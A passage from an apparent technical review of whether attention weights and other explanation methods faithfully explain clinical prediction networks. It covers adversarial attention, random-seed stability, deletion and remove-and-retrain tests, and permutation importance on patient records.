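Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to shuffling the attention weights and searching for alternative ones. A trained network computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single trained network would produce those weights across a whole dataset.

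Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a set of attention weights can be an explanation without being the only one. When the network reduces a long text to one number, many sets of weights are bound to give the same output. Because the weights sum to 1, two can be chosen freely when there are three visits, and 1,857 when there are 1,858 words. They also pointed out that nobody had measured how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs, so it was unclear how different a set of weights had to be to count as surprising.

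They proposed four tests of their own. In the first, they fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the network to see whether the task needed attention at all. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia. It hardly changed on two news datasets, which they dropped from the later tests because attention that contributes nothing to a network cannot explain it.

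Replacing learned attention weights with equal ones after training can lower F1 much more than training with equal weights from the start. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced the weights in a trained anaemia network, F1 fell from 0.924 to 0.708, compared with a loss of 4 points in Wiegreffe and Pinter's retraining experiment. A network trained with equal weights can adjust its hidden states to suit them, so retraining measures what the task requires. A reader of an attention map wants to know what that particular network depends on, and replacing the weights after training comes closer to measuring this.

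For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On negative diabetes summaries, the attention weights already varied a lot between runs, which makes the very different weights Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's case against the adversarial search, but it also gives someone with a single trained network less reason to trust its attention map.

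The third test measures whether the trained LSTM's attention weights are useful to another model. The weights are frozen and used to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. For comparison, the same network is also guided by equal weights, by weights it learned itself, and by weights from an adversary.

| Weights guiding the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
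| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned on its own. On the diabetes data, the adversarial weights did much worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and carry some information about which words matter.

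On the anaemia dataset, however, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few informative words are hard to replace there, so the adversary had to stay closer to the original weights than on the other tasks.

The adversary comes from the fourth test, which answers their own objection to the search. They trained a second network from end to end, on all the texts at once, to copy the first network's predictions while using different weights. For each text, training minimised

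(difference in prediction) − λ × KL(adversary's weights ‖ original weights)

A larger λ pushes the adversary's attention weights further from the original's. On diabetes, one adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.775 with a divergence of 0.41 (the maximum is 0.69). On anaemia, another reached an F1 of 0.942 with a divergence of 0.48. So whole networks can have different attention weights and predict equally well, although their weights are less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found for individual texts. Adversaries were hardest to find for positive diabetes summaries, where shuffling had also mattered most.

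The two diabetes results for adversaries come from different networks. The weights that scored 0.503 as a guide came from an adversary with a larger λ, whose own F1 had dropped to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't report a guide score for the more accurate adversary's weights. This makes the low score weaker evidence that adversarial weights are worse explanations of equally good predictions.

A more basic limit of the third test is that it doesn't establish that the LSTM relied on the words it weighted heavily. The test scores the simple network against the true labels, so it supports only the claim that the LSTM's weights pick out words that are informative about those labels. The LSTM had also processed the whole summary before it set the weights, so the weights might pass some information about its prediction to the simple network.

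### What both sides accept

Both papers agree that an LSTM's attention weights correlate only weakly with gradient-based and leave-one-out measures of importance, and that very different weights can accompany nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should make people cautious about looking for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model in its attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that several explanations may be valid at once, and that the attention component might be very unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. Attention maps may still look plausible to people, which neither paper tests.

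The remaining disagreement is mostly about what standard an explanation must meet. To explain why a network predicted a particular risk for a patient, an attention map would have to rule out other explanations, and on the evidence so far it usually doesn't. It can still be of some help to readers who only want a rough list of informative words.

Neely and colleagues dispute even the agreed part, arguing that comparing attention with gradients makes sense only if gradients are nearly ideal, as Chaszczewicz (2023) reports in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* They found little correlation among a range of importance measures. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, though, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention on almost every dataset. Chaszczewicz considers the wider debate unresolved and mentions work by Vashishth and colleagues suggesting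 that attention explains some language tasks better than others. Most of the tests described here involve classifying a single text, which is the closest of those tasks to predicting risk from a single record.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) partly defend attention weights as explanations in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They estimated how much information the hidden states at each attention rank carry about the model's output. For an LSTM with the standard attention mechanism, the rankings by weight and by information had an average correlation of 0.92, so the most heavily weighted hidden states were usually the most informative. When the weights were nearly equal, their order was a poor guide to which hidden states were more informative.

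When Wen and colleagues trained adversaries by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, the correlation fell by only 0.05 on diabetes and 0.02 on anaemia. Two networks can therefore make similar predictions and both weight their most informative hidden states, yet put their weight on different words, which makes the result less favourable to attention than it looks. The networks can probably do this because a recurrent network can store the same information at different positions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not connect the hidden states to the original words, which are what a reader of the attention map sees.

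### Training the network to keep its weights honest

If the trouble lies in hidden states that have drifted away from their inputs, a developer can try to hold them closer during training. The conicity penalty of Mohankumar and colleagues, which makes hidden states less alike, is one such attempt. Tutek and Šnajder tried several others. One adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state hₜ and the embedding vₜ of the word at that position:

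penalty = (δ / n) × Σₜ ‖hₜ − vₜ‖²

Here n is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides some words during training and trains the network to predict them from the rest, which favors hidden states that retain information about individual words. A simpler method attaches the embedding directly to the hidden state.

The results for anaemia, with the standard mechanism, were as follows.

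| Training | F1 | Loss with equal weights | Loss with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.924 | 0.216 | 0.224 |
| Embedding attached | 0.928 | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| Distance penalty | 0.913 | 0.314 | 0.276 |
| Guessing hidden words | 0.897 | 0.350 | 0.377 |

Tutek and Šnajder count a larger loss as an improvement because it means that fewer alternative maps fit the network's predictions. By that standard, attaching the embedding did not help. The distance penalty and the word-guessing task did, but they lowered F1 by 1 to 3 points.

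Even the ordinary anaemia network lost 22 points when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled its weights, compared with 4 or 5 points for networks that classified short news items and film reviews. They found that longer texts generally made the networks more sensitive to shuffling. The claim that shuffling barely matters is therefore too strong for clinical documents.

A prediction can be sensitive to attention weights without the attention map being faithful, because a network could depend heavily on the weight at one position whose hidden state summarises a paragraph elsewhere. Tutek and Šnajder also checked how much information the hidden states retain about their own words, and all the methods they could measure increased this information on the anaemia task. They call the improvement "by no means foolproof", and no clinician evaluated the maps.

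### From words to visits, and to RETAIN

A patient's coded history can be far shorter than a discharge summary, which leaves fewer attention weights to rearrange. The average MIMIC-IV patient has 3.6 visits, so a random shuffle will often leave the largest weight where it was. Coded histories also tend to repeat chronic diagnoses from visit to visit, so moving weight between two visits with nearly the same codes should change the prediction little.

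It is also less clear that models of coded visits need attention. Attention added about 10 points of AUC on clinical notes, but in the heart failure study by Choi and colleagues, the RNN with standard attention did no better than the plain RNN. This comparison differs slightly from Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, which would keep the attention layer and fix its weights to be equal. The 2021 review *Time Series Prediction using Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* found that most studies used attention to highlight important visits or codes without measuring its effect on performance.

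RETAIN should avoid one of the problems that Jain and Wallace identified, because it weights single-visit embeddings, much as their simple network weights single-word vectors. The simple network had higher correlations, up to 0.89 on clinical notes, which is a reason to expect RETAIN to do better than an ordinary recurrent model with attention.

The resemblance is incomplete because RETAIN generates the weights for each visit with recurrent networks that also read the other visits. The gradient test would not detect this dependence because it holds the attention fixed, as the contribution score does. A leave-one-out test would detect it. The closest evidence of that kind on coded records comes from Yu and colleagues, who deleted diagnoses and found a correlation of 0.19 for RETAIN.

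Separate embeddings also do nothing to make the weights unique. In the worked example of RETAIN, the three visits had weights of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Before weighting, visit 1 was worth nothing, visit 2 was worth 2.0 and visit 3 was worth −0.4, so the contributions came to 0.36 and the risk was 16%. Weights of 0.82, 0.18 and 0 give exactly the same total:

0.82 × 0 + 0.18 × 2.0 + 0 × (−0.4) = 0.36

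The new map puts most of the weight on a visit that contributes nothing. The divergence between the two maps is 0.38, close to the divergence for the diabetes adversary that matched the original model's F1. Visit 2's contribution score also falls from 0.60 to 0.36, and visit 3 no longer lowers the risk.

This shows only that other weights would give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies in full, because RETAIN's trained networks might never produce those weights. Shuffling the original weights in the same example gives risks from 11% to 30%, so a RETAIN model can be sensitive to its weights even when some other weights would leave its prediction unchanged.

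There is weak evidence that the real RETAIN is sensitive too. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of one patient's visits, the predicted risk fell substantially, and this change must have come entirely through α and β. However, the experiment covers only one patient and does not separate the effect of the visit weights in α, which an attention map displays, from the effect of β.

### Few tests on coded records

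No published study appears to shuffle RETAIN's visit weights or train an adversary against them. In 2021, Jin and colleagues, who name RETAIN as the best-known model of its kind, warned against reading attention as a direct measure of contribution in medicine and called for more studies. Later comparisons on clinical sequences have mostly deleted or masked inputs without changing the attention mechanism.

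In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained four kinds of attention model to classify diabetes from structured Korean national health survey data, which contain no visit sequences. In all four, the attention on each variable matched conventional effect sizes poorly. This mismatch doesn't prove that the attention misrepresents the model, because an effect size measures how a variable relates to diabetes in the population rather than in the model.

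*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) reports the most direct test on clinical measurements over time. Its model forecasts the next value of a measurement in intensive care, such as lactate. For each variable, the model uses the latest value, the time since that measurement and the latest rate of change. Attention combines these across variables, without a recurrent hidden state. As in RETAIN, each weight applies to a vector built from one identifiable part of the record.

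For every forecast, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, from about 0.002. Removing the three smallest weights changed the error by about 0.00001. They concluded that the weights are faithful.

The result shows that this model depends on its largest weights, a dependence that tests of many of the text classifiers did not find. Removing the smallest weights was an easy test to pass, because a weight near zero has almost no effect on a weighted sum. The study did not test the removal of three weights chosen at random, or look for different weights that would give the same forecast. The error for oxygen saturation grew about 130-fold, probably in part because the rescaled weights produced combinations that did not occur in training. The model forecasts measurements a short time ahead,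 so the finding may not hold for a recurrent model that predicts heart failure from years of coded visits.

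## Whether attention maps repeat across training runs and pass deletion tests

Two networks with the same design and training records still end up different, because training starts from random values and processes the records in random order. A number called the random seed determines the starting values and the order. Clinicians see attention maps only from the one network their hospital deploys. A network trained with another seed might have been just as accurate but highlighted different visits for the same patient.

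### Ten seeds, ten maps

Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention varied between seeds on some diabetes summaries. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, studied this more systematically by training each network ten times, changing only the seed, on most of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used, including both sets of discharge summaries. Some of the networks were LSTMs and others were convolutional networks (CNNs), which process short runs of neighbouring words instead of going through the text step by step.

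Accuracy varied little across seeds. The LSTM averaged 87.7% on the diabetes task (standard deviation 1.4 percentage points) and 91.6% on the anaemia task (standard deviation 0.5 percentage points).

The attention maps varied much more. For each text, Madhyastha and Jain took the 20% of words with the most attention in each run and compared the lists by their Jaccard distance:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (words in both lists / words in either list)

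On average, 40 to 60% of the most important items differed between seeds. Maps for the diabetes summaries were among the least stable, and the LSTMs' maps were less stable than the CNNs'.

That range seems to be a Jaccard distance. If so, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because two lists of equal length at a distance of 50% share two thirds of their words. Lists drawn at random would share only a fifth, for a distance of 89%. The seeds agree much better than chance, but about a third of the highlighted words depend on which seed the developer used.

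The instability in the diabetes summaries also affects heavily weighted words. The top 20% of a summary is about 370 words, many of which probably have weights too small for a reader to notice. But Madhyastha and Jain also compared whole maps by relative entropy (the KL measure from the adversarial tests), which depends mostly on the heavily weighted words, and the maps for the diabetes summaries were again unstable.

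Gradients varied between seeds in much the same way as attention, and so did LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from the networks themselves.

### Averaging the parameters

Madhyastha and Jain proposed a remedy, weight averaging. The "weights" here are all the learned numbers in the network, not the attention weights. Training adjusts these numbers after every small batch of examples, and their method keeps a running average:

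average ← average + (current values − average) / (batches so far + 1)

At the end of each pass through the data, the average replaces the current values and training continues from there. A second version updates the average only after unusually large steps.

Averaging reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by a mean of 72%. For the CNN on the diabetes task, it fell from 2.26 points to 0.25, but mean accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%. The LSTM kept its accuracy on that task, and its standard deviation fell from 1.44 points to 0.60. The maps also became more alike, though not identical. In one example, the relative entropy between seeds fell by about 60%.

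Agreement between seeds is a weak standard on its own, because a network that gave every word the same weight would produce identical but useless maps from every seed.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, tried to make attention more stable without losing what the original attention shows. In their example, replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" in a one-line review changed both the attention map and the prediction, which went from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. Their method looks for substitute attention weights that keep the prediction close to the original, give the most weight to mostly the same words, and can be changed slightly with hardly any effect on the prediction. They report more stable maps with almost no loss of accuracy.

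The last condition, that small changes in the attention weights should barely affect the prediction, is an odd one for an explanation. Jain and Wallace treated a prediction that hardly moves when the attention changes as evidence against attention as an explanation, and Tutek and Šnajder counted greater sensitivity as an improvement. The two standards don't strictly conflict, because Hu and colleagues require insensitivity only to small changes. But their stated ideal is a prediction that doesn't change under a disturbance of any size, which would mean the attention weights had no effect on it.

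### What an unstable map is still good for

When two blood tests carry nearly the same information, one network may rely on the first and another on the second. Their attention maps would then differ, though both could be faithful. This makes it doubtful that, as Madhyastha and Jain hold, the factors behind a well-performing network's decisions should be roughly the same whatever the seed. Individual predictions also vary between seeds, mostly for cases with predicted probabilities near 50%, so some differences between maps may reflect real differences in how the networks assess the patient.

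An unstable map can therefore still correctly explain the network a hospital deploys. That is enough for an engineer who wants to know why the network flagged a patient, but not for a clinician who takes the highlighted visit as a sign of what matters in the disease, because the highlight may result from the random seed used in training. The maps may also change when the hospital retrains the network, even if its accuracy stays the same.

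A developer could train several networks and highlight only the visits that receive high attention in most of them. A clinician would probably learn more about the data from such a map, but it would no longer explain any single network's prediction.

### Deletion tests

Repeated training can't establish whether a map is right about the deployed network. For that, an analyst has to experiment on the network itself. Shuffling and adversarial weights change the attention and leave the record alone, whereas a deletion test removes part of the record and runs the network again. Two measures are common:

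comprehensiveness = prediction from the full record − prediction without the marked inputs

sufficiency = prediction from the full record − prediction from the marked inputs alone

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction falls when the marked inputs are deleted. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, meaning that the prediction holds up when all the other inputs are deleted.

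The model without attention gave the toy patient a risk of 22%. Suppose an explanation marks the third visit, which contains atrial fibrillation and furosemide. Blanking that visit lowers the risk to 2%, so comprehensiveness is 20 percentage points. Keeping only that visit gives a risk of 19%, so sufficiency is 3 points. An explanation that marked the first two visits instead would have a comprehensiveness of 3 points and a sufficiency of 20.

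Because these tests remove all the marked inputs at once, they can detect the effect of redundant inputs, which leave-one-out misses. If either of two codes is enough to keep the predicted risk high, deleting one changes it little, but deleting both lowers it.

### The PyHealth comparison

The broadest recent deletion test on clinical sequences is the 2026 study by Fan and colleagues. They explained predictions of death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis from a transformer, StageNet, and StageNet with the added attention layer, giving nine model-task pairs. The datasets ranged from about 138,000 to 221,000 samples, but the team explained only about 1,000 random samples per task because some methods are slow.

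The comparison covered six methods and a baseline that marks inputs at random. LIME and SHAP use only the network's inputs and outputs. Integrated gradients moves the input in small steps from a neutral reference to its real values and adds up the gradients along the way. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity at those two endpoints. GIM is a gradient method adapted to attention layers. Chefer and colleagues developed the sixth method, which weights attention maps by gradients. It needs an attention layer, so it could run on only six of the nine pairs.

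Fan and colleagues scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). For the toy patient, the explanation that marks the third visit scores 0.19 and the other scores 0.02. The table shows how many pairs each method won.

| Method | Against random | Against integrated gradients | Against gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
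| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 6 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |

Gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four of six pairs and every other method in at least five. DeepLIFT and LIME each lost to random marking in three of nine pairs, and all three of DeepLIFT's losses were on models with attention. An explanation from either method could therefore be less faithful than random marking, and a reader would have no way of knowing.

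The lead over integrated gradients is weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, a given method would still win at least four about a third of the time. These comparisons weren't independent, because they shared patients and networks. Another random seed might also have changed the close results. Fan and colleagues call the two methods comparable in faithfulness. The difference in speed is much clearer. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which would cut the total to roughly three hours.

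They conclude that attention "when leveraged properly" is an efficient and faithful explanation. The qualification matters because they did not test raw attention weights, which most attention maps display. They also did not test permutation importance. Their methods are part of PyHealth, an open-source toolkit that Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe in *PyHealth 2.0*, so other researchers could add raw attention weights and permutation importance to the comparison.

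### How gradient weighting changes a map

A transformer computes several attention maps in parallel in each layer, one for each head. Each map contains every event's weights over all the events, so a model with three layers and four heads per layer produces 48 million weights for a patient with 2,000 events.

Rollout combines attention maps by averaging the heads in each layer and multiplying the layers together. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that it gives the same map whichever outcome is being explained. In a model that predicts whether a patient will die, the maps for death and survival would be identical.

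Their own method starts from the outcome. For each layer b, it computes

Āᵇ = I + mean over heads of (∇Aᵇ ⊙ Rᵇ)⁺

Aᵇ is the table of attention weights in that layer. ∇Aᵇ is the gradient, or how fast the output for the chosen outcome rises as each attention weight rises. Rᵇ is a relevance score, which the method obtains by dividing the output among the network's parts, layer by layer, from the end back to the start. The ⁺ sets negative products to zero. The identity matrix I accounts for the part of each event's vector that skips the attention step. Multiplying the layers gives the final table:

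C = Ā¹ · Ā² · … · Āᴮ

The transformer makes its prediction from one special position that summarises the record, and the row of C for that position contains a score for every event.

A simpler version multiplies the gradient by the attention weight instead of by R, and Fan and colleagues describe the method this way. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses a similar version for models that read images and text, and explains that it favours connections that the network uses and that help the current prediction.

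In the simple version, applied to the three-visit RETAIN example, the gradient of the raw output with respect to a visit's weight equals that visit's contribution before weighting.

| Visit | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0 |

The raw map has its tallest bar over visit 3, which lowers the risk, while the gradient-weighted map puts all the weight on visit 2. A visit's attention weight times its gradient exactly equals the sum of RETAIN's contribution scores for that visit. So the result of Fan and colleagues, who did not test RETAIN, is more encouraging for contribution scores than for bare attention weights. However, setting negative products to zero removes visit 3 from the map instead of showing it as protective. An analyst would have to compute a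 second map for the opposite outcome to see it.

Chefer and colleagues reported that their method clearly outperformed existing ones, including raw attention, but they tested it only on images and one text task. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists the need for access to the model's internals as the method's main limitation. A hospital that buys a closed product may therefore be unable to compute these maps.

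### Unnatural patients, and retraining as a way round them

A deletion test can produce an implausible patient record. If an analyst deletes the diabetes diagnosis from a record that still contains insulin and years of high glucose readings, the result is probably unlike anything in the network's training data. The prediction may then change because the record is strange rather than because the diagnosis was important.

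It is also unclear what deletion should mean. Blanking the toy patient's third visit gave a risk of 2%, but removing it, so that the sequence ends at the second visit, gives 6%. Deleting a diagnosis code leaves a zero, which is common in real records. A blood pressure has no such neutral value, so the analyst has to choose a replacement. That choice may favour some methods, such as integrated gradients, which measures change from a reference value. A deletion test that uses the same value as its replacement measures something close to that.

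Comparing a method with random deletion partly addresses the objection. Random deletions also produce unrealistic patient records, so if a method beats them, unrealistic records probably don't explain its whole advantage. But a method could still do well by picking the inputs whose removal disrupts the record most.

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, used a different safeguard, called remove and retrain. They predicted death in hospital using 164 variables from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays. For each explanation method, they replaced the most important 10% of each patient's inputs with average values in both the training and test data, then trained a new network and measured its performance. They repeated this for 20%, 30% and so on. Because the new network has seen such records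 in training, a loss of performance should come from missing information.

Meng and colleagues tested raw attention in IMV-LSTM, a recurrent model with attention over variables and time. They scored each method by the area under its curve of performance against the share of inputs removed, where lower is better. With performance measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, attention scored 0.533, random marking 0.669 and integrated gradients 0.465. The best method, ArchDetect, which records how the output changes when one input switches between zero and its real value, scored 0.382. Raw attention was clearly better than chance in this model, but it ranked sixth of twelve methods on this measure and ninth when they measured performance by AUC.

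The study also tested "feature permutation", which shuffles one input among patients and records how much each patient's prediction changes. It did about as well as random marking on all four sequence models. Despite the similar name, permutation importance is a different method that measures the loss of accuracy over a cohort, so we can infer little about it from this result. Each shuffle also changed only one variable at one hour, out of 3,936 such inputs per patient, and an LSTM can probably recover most of the lost information from the readings an hour before and after.

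Retraining avoids the unnatural patients that deletion creates, but it can give a faithful explanation a poor score. If the deployed network relied on one of two nearly identical blood tests, a faithful explanation would mark that test, but a network retrained without it would use the other and perform as well as before. Remove and retrain is therefore closer to a test of which inputs carry information that the rest of the record lacks. An ordinary deletion test uses the deployed network, so it is the better choice for questions about that network, despite the unnatural patients.

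### Checking explanations against what went wrong

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, compared explanations with the known cause of each event, which hospitals rarely record, instead of using deletion tests. One of their two Australian datasets covered adult ward patients, and the models predicted an alert for deterioration within eight hours. The hospital's system stored which vital sign had triggered each alert. For correct predictions, they checked whether the top feature in the explanation matched the trigger.

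It matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on a tree-based model, 69% for SHAP on a neural network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. Without the cases in which an administrative feature such as length of stay came first, all three matched in 75 to 80%.

The match rate depends on both the model and the explanation and can't separate their effects, so a mismatch doesn't mean that the explanation was wrong about the model. The tree-based model may really have relied on length of stay to predict a breathing crisis, and a faithful explanation would then have to put length of stay first.

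Their comparison of methods is easier to interpret. On the ward data, the methods agreed on the top feature for 84% of patients, on the top two for 20% and on the top three for less than 3%. On the other dataset, which covers readmission of children, they agreed on the top feature for 55%. If a display listed three reasons, those reasons would therefore depend heavily on the developer's choice of method. Across five training runs, SHAP's cohort rankings changed little, while those from deep Taylor decomposition were the least consistent. None of these models processed sequences or used attention, so the figures are only a rough guide to what happens with recurrent networks.

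### Explanations of large transformers for health records

The newest patient-record models are transformers trained on millions of patients, and some now give a score to every event, or token, in the record. So far, their developers have mostly checked whether the scores look sensible.

X-FEMR, Huang and colleagues' method, applies SHAP to a second model that imitates the original, which has 141 million parameters. Numeric values and the timing of events contributed most to the imitation's predictions, and the codes themselves contributed less. The explanation can only be as faithful as the imitation, whose quality is uneven. For transfers to intensive care, the imitation missed three quarters of the positive cases (recall 0.25). Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two models, and they did not test whether deleting the highlighted events would change the original model's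 prediction.

Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, apply integrated gradients directly to their own model, BERT-LER, rather than to an imitation of it. They trained BERT-LER on about half of a dataset of 75 million patients. The model receives each laboratory result as a test code plus one of ten percentile bands, and the score for a result covers both. They chose integrated gradients partly because methods that delete events one at a time become slow on long records.

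BERT-LER predicted loss of asthma control with an AUC of 0.68, against 0.59 for RETAIN. Its top-ranked events included codes for asthma severity, frequent use of reliever inhalers and obesity, all known risk factors. Many of its top-ranked events also ranked highly in RETAIN. In predicting whether an anaemia test would be normal or abnormal, BERT-LER's top features included red blood cell measurements, while none of RETAIN's had a clear link to anaemia. BERT-LER's explanations are therefore more plausible on that task. But RETAIN also predicted the anaemia results less well (0.80 against 0.91), so its list could still faithfully reflect the features that the weaker model used.

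Du and colleagues say that their validation was qualitative and leave formal tests of faithfulness and stability to future work. Integrated gradients did well in the PyHealth comparison, which gives some indirect support to their choice, although the networks there were different. The method also runs the model on unnatural patients. It starts from a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no event in the vocabulary, and moves toward the real record through inputs that represent something like half a diagnosis of asthma.

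## How permutation importance is computed for patient histories

Deletion tests need a replacement for each value they remove, and permutation importance uses values from other patients. To test blood pressure, for example, the analyst gives each patient another patient's readings. The dataset contains the same readings as before, but they no longer carry information about who fell ill. The analyst then measures how much worse the trained model's predictions become. This works for any kind of model because it needs only the inputs, the outputs and the true outcomes.

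### From random forests to model reliance

Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), proposed the method for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the cases, and the cases left over, called out-of-bag cases, are available for testing it. The procedure has four steps:

1. After growing a tree, shuffle one variable's values among its out-of-bag cases.
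2. Run the altered cases through the tree and record the class it gives each one.
3. When all the trees are finished, take the majority vote for each case and count the errors.
4. Report the percentage increase over the error rate on the unaltered out-of-bag cases.

In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that issue alone did about as well as one trained on all 16.

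Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a general form, which they call model reliance. It applies to any fixed model and any loss, meaning a penalty for each prediction that grows with the error:

reliance (ratio) = loss after switching / loss before switching

reliance (difference) = loss after switching − loss before switching

"Switching" means that each patient's value of the variable comes from another patient, while the outcome and all other variables stay in place. A ratio of 2 means switching doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the variable. Within one model, the ratio and the difference rank the variables identically, because the loss before switching is the same for all of them. The two measures can disagree between models. If switching raises one model's error rate from 1% to 3%,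 the ratio is 3 and the difference is 2 percentage points, while a rise from 20% to 30% in another model gives a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 10 points.

A ratio below 1, or a negative difference, means the model predicts better with other patients' values. This can happen by chance when a variable is useless, or because the model treats a variable as raising the risk when the variable actually lowers it.

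Breiman's approach effectively shuffles a variable's values among patients once, at random. Fisher and colleagues instead average over every pairing of one patient's value with another patient's record, which takes 999,000 predictions per variable for 1,000 patients. When that is too slow, they suggest splitting the patients into two halves and swapping values between the halves, which takes only 1,000 predictions.

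### Four patients

Suppose a model's predicted risk is one laboratory value. Two patients who had the outcome (cases) have values of 4 and 3, and two who did not (controls) have values of 2 and 1. Every case ranks above every control, so the AUC is 1. If a shuffle swaps the 3 and the 2, the cases have 4 and 2 and the controls have 3 and 1. The case now ranks above the control in only three of the four case-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

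There are 24 ways to arrange the four values. The AUC depends only on which two values the cases receive, and the six possible pairs are equally likely.

| Values the cases receive | AUC |
|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 1 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 |

The average AUC after shuffling is 0.5, so the permutation importance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is the highest possible average importance for a model with a single input, because shuffling that input reduces the model to guessing. If the original AUC had been 0.8, the importance would have been 0.3.

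The error rate also gives a difference of 0.5 here. If the model flags every patient with a value above 2.5, it makes no errors before the shuffle and gets half the patients wrong on average afterwards. The ratio is undefined because the error rate before the shuffle is zero. The all-pairs method of Fisher and colleagues gives an error rate of two thirds instead of a half, because no patient keeps their own value. In an ordinary shuffle of four values, each patient has a one in four chance of doing so. With 1,000 patients, that chance falls to one in 1,000 and the discrepancy becomes negligible.

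### Choices that change the score

The analyst has to decide whether to shuffle a feature's values among the training patients or among new ones. If a network relied on a column of random numbers, that column scores about zero on new patients. It could score highly on the training patients, because the network may have memorised which number went with which outcome. *Machine learning models enhance detection of arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy*, a study of an inherited heart-muscle disease, therefore calculated both scores. It uses the training score to show what the model depends on and the test score to show whether that dependence holds in unseen patients. *Boosted decision trees* (2022) treats a variable that matters only in the training data as a possible source of overfitting.

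*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) notes that analysts can use either training or held-out data for models other than random forests. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can be good enough if the class of models is simple relative to the number of patients. A recurrent network with many thousands of parameters probably doesn't meet that condition, so held-out patients are the safer choice.

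The number of shuffles also matters, because a single shuffle in the four-patient example could have given any importance from 0 to 1. Sood (2021), in *Interpreting Black-Box Models using Hierarchical and Temporal Feature Abstractions*, saw only minor changes after 20 shuffles, though that number will depend on the data. More shuffles don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of patients. If a test set has only ten cases, a thousand shuffles give a precise score for those ten cases but only a rough one for the population. For this reason, *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) treats the shuffles and the set of patients as separate sources of variation. Retraining the network adds a third, since equally accurate models can rely on different variables.

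The choice of accuracy measure is especially important when the outcome is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients die and the model never predicts a risk above 50%. Its accuracy is 99%, because it is right about all the survivors. Shuffling a variable may scramble the ranking of patients by risk and lower the AUC from 0.85 to 0.60, but if every predicted risk stays below 50%, accuracy stays at 99% and the variable's importance is zero. As *Compensation of feature selection biases accompanied with improved predictive performance* explains, measures based on the error rate give more weight to the larger class, while the AUC favours neither. *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2013) introduced an AUC version for unbalanced data. Plain accuracy is still used, for example with an LSTM that predicts readmission to intensive care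 (*Predicting ICU Readmission from Electronic Health Records via BERTopic*).

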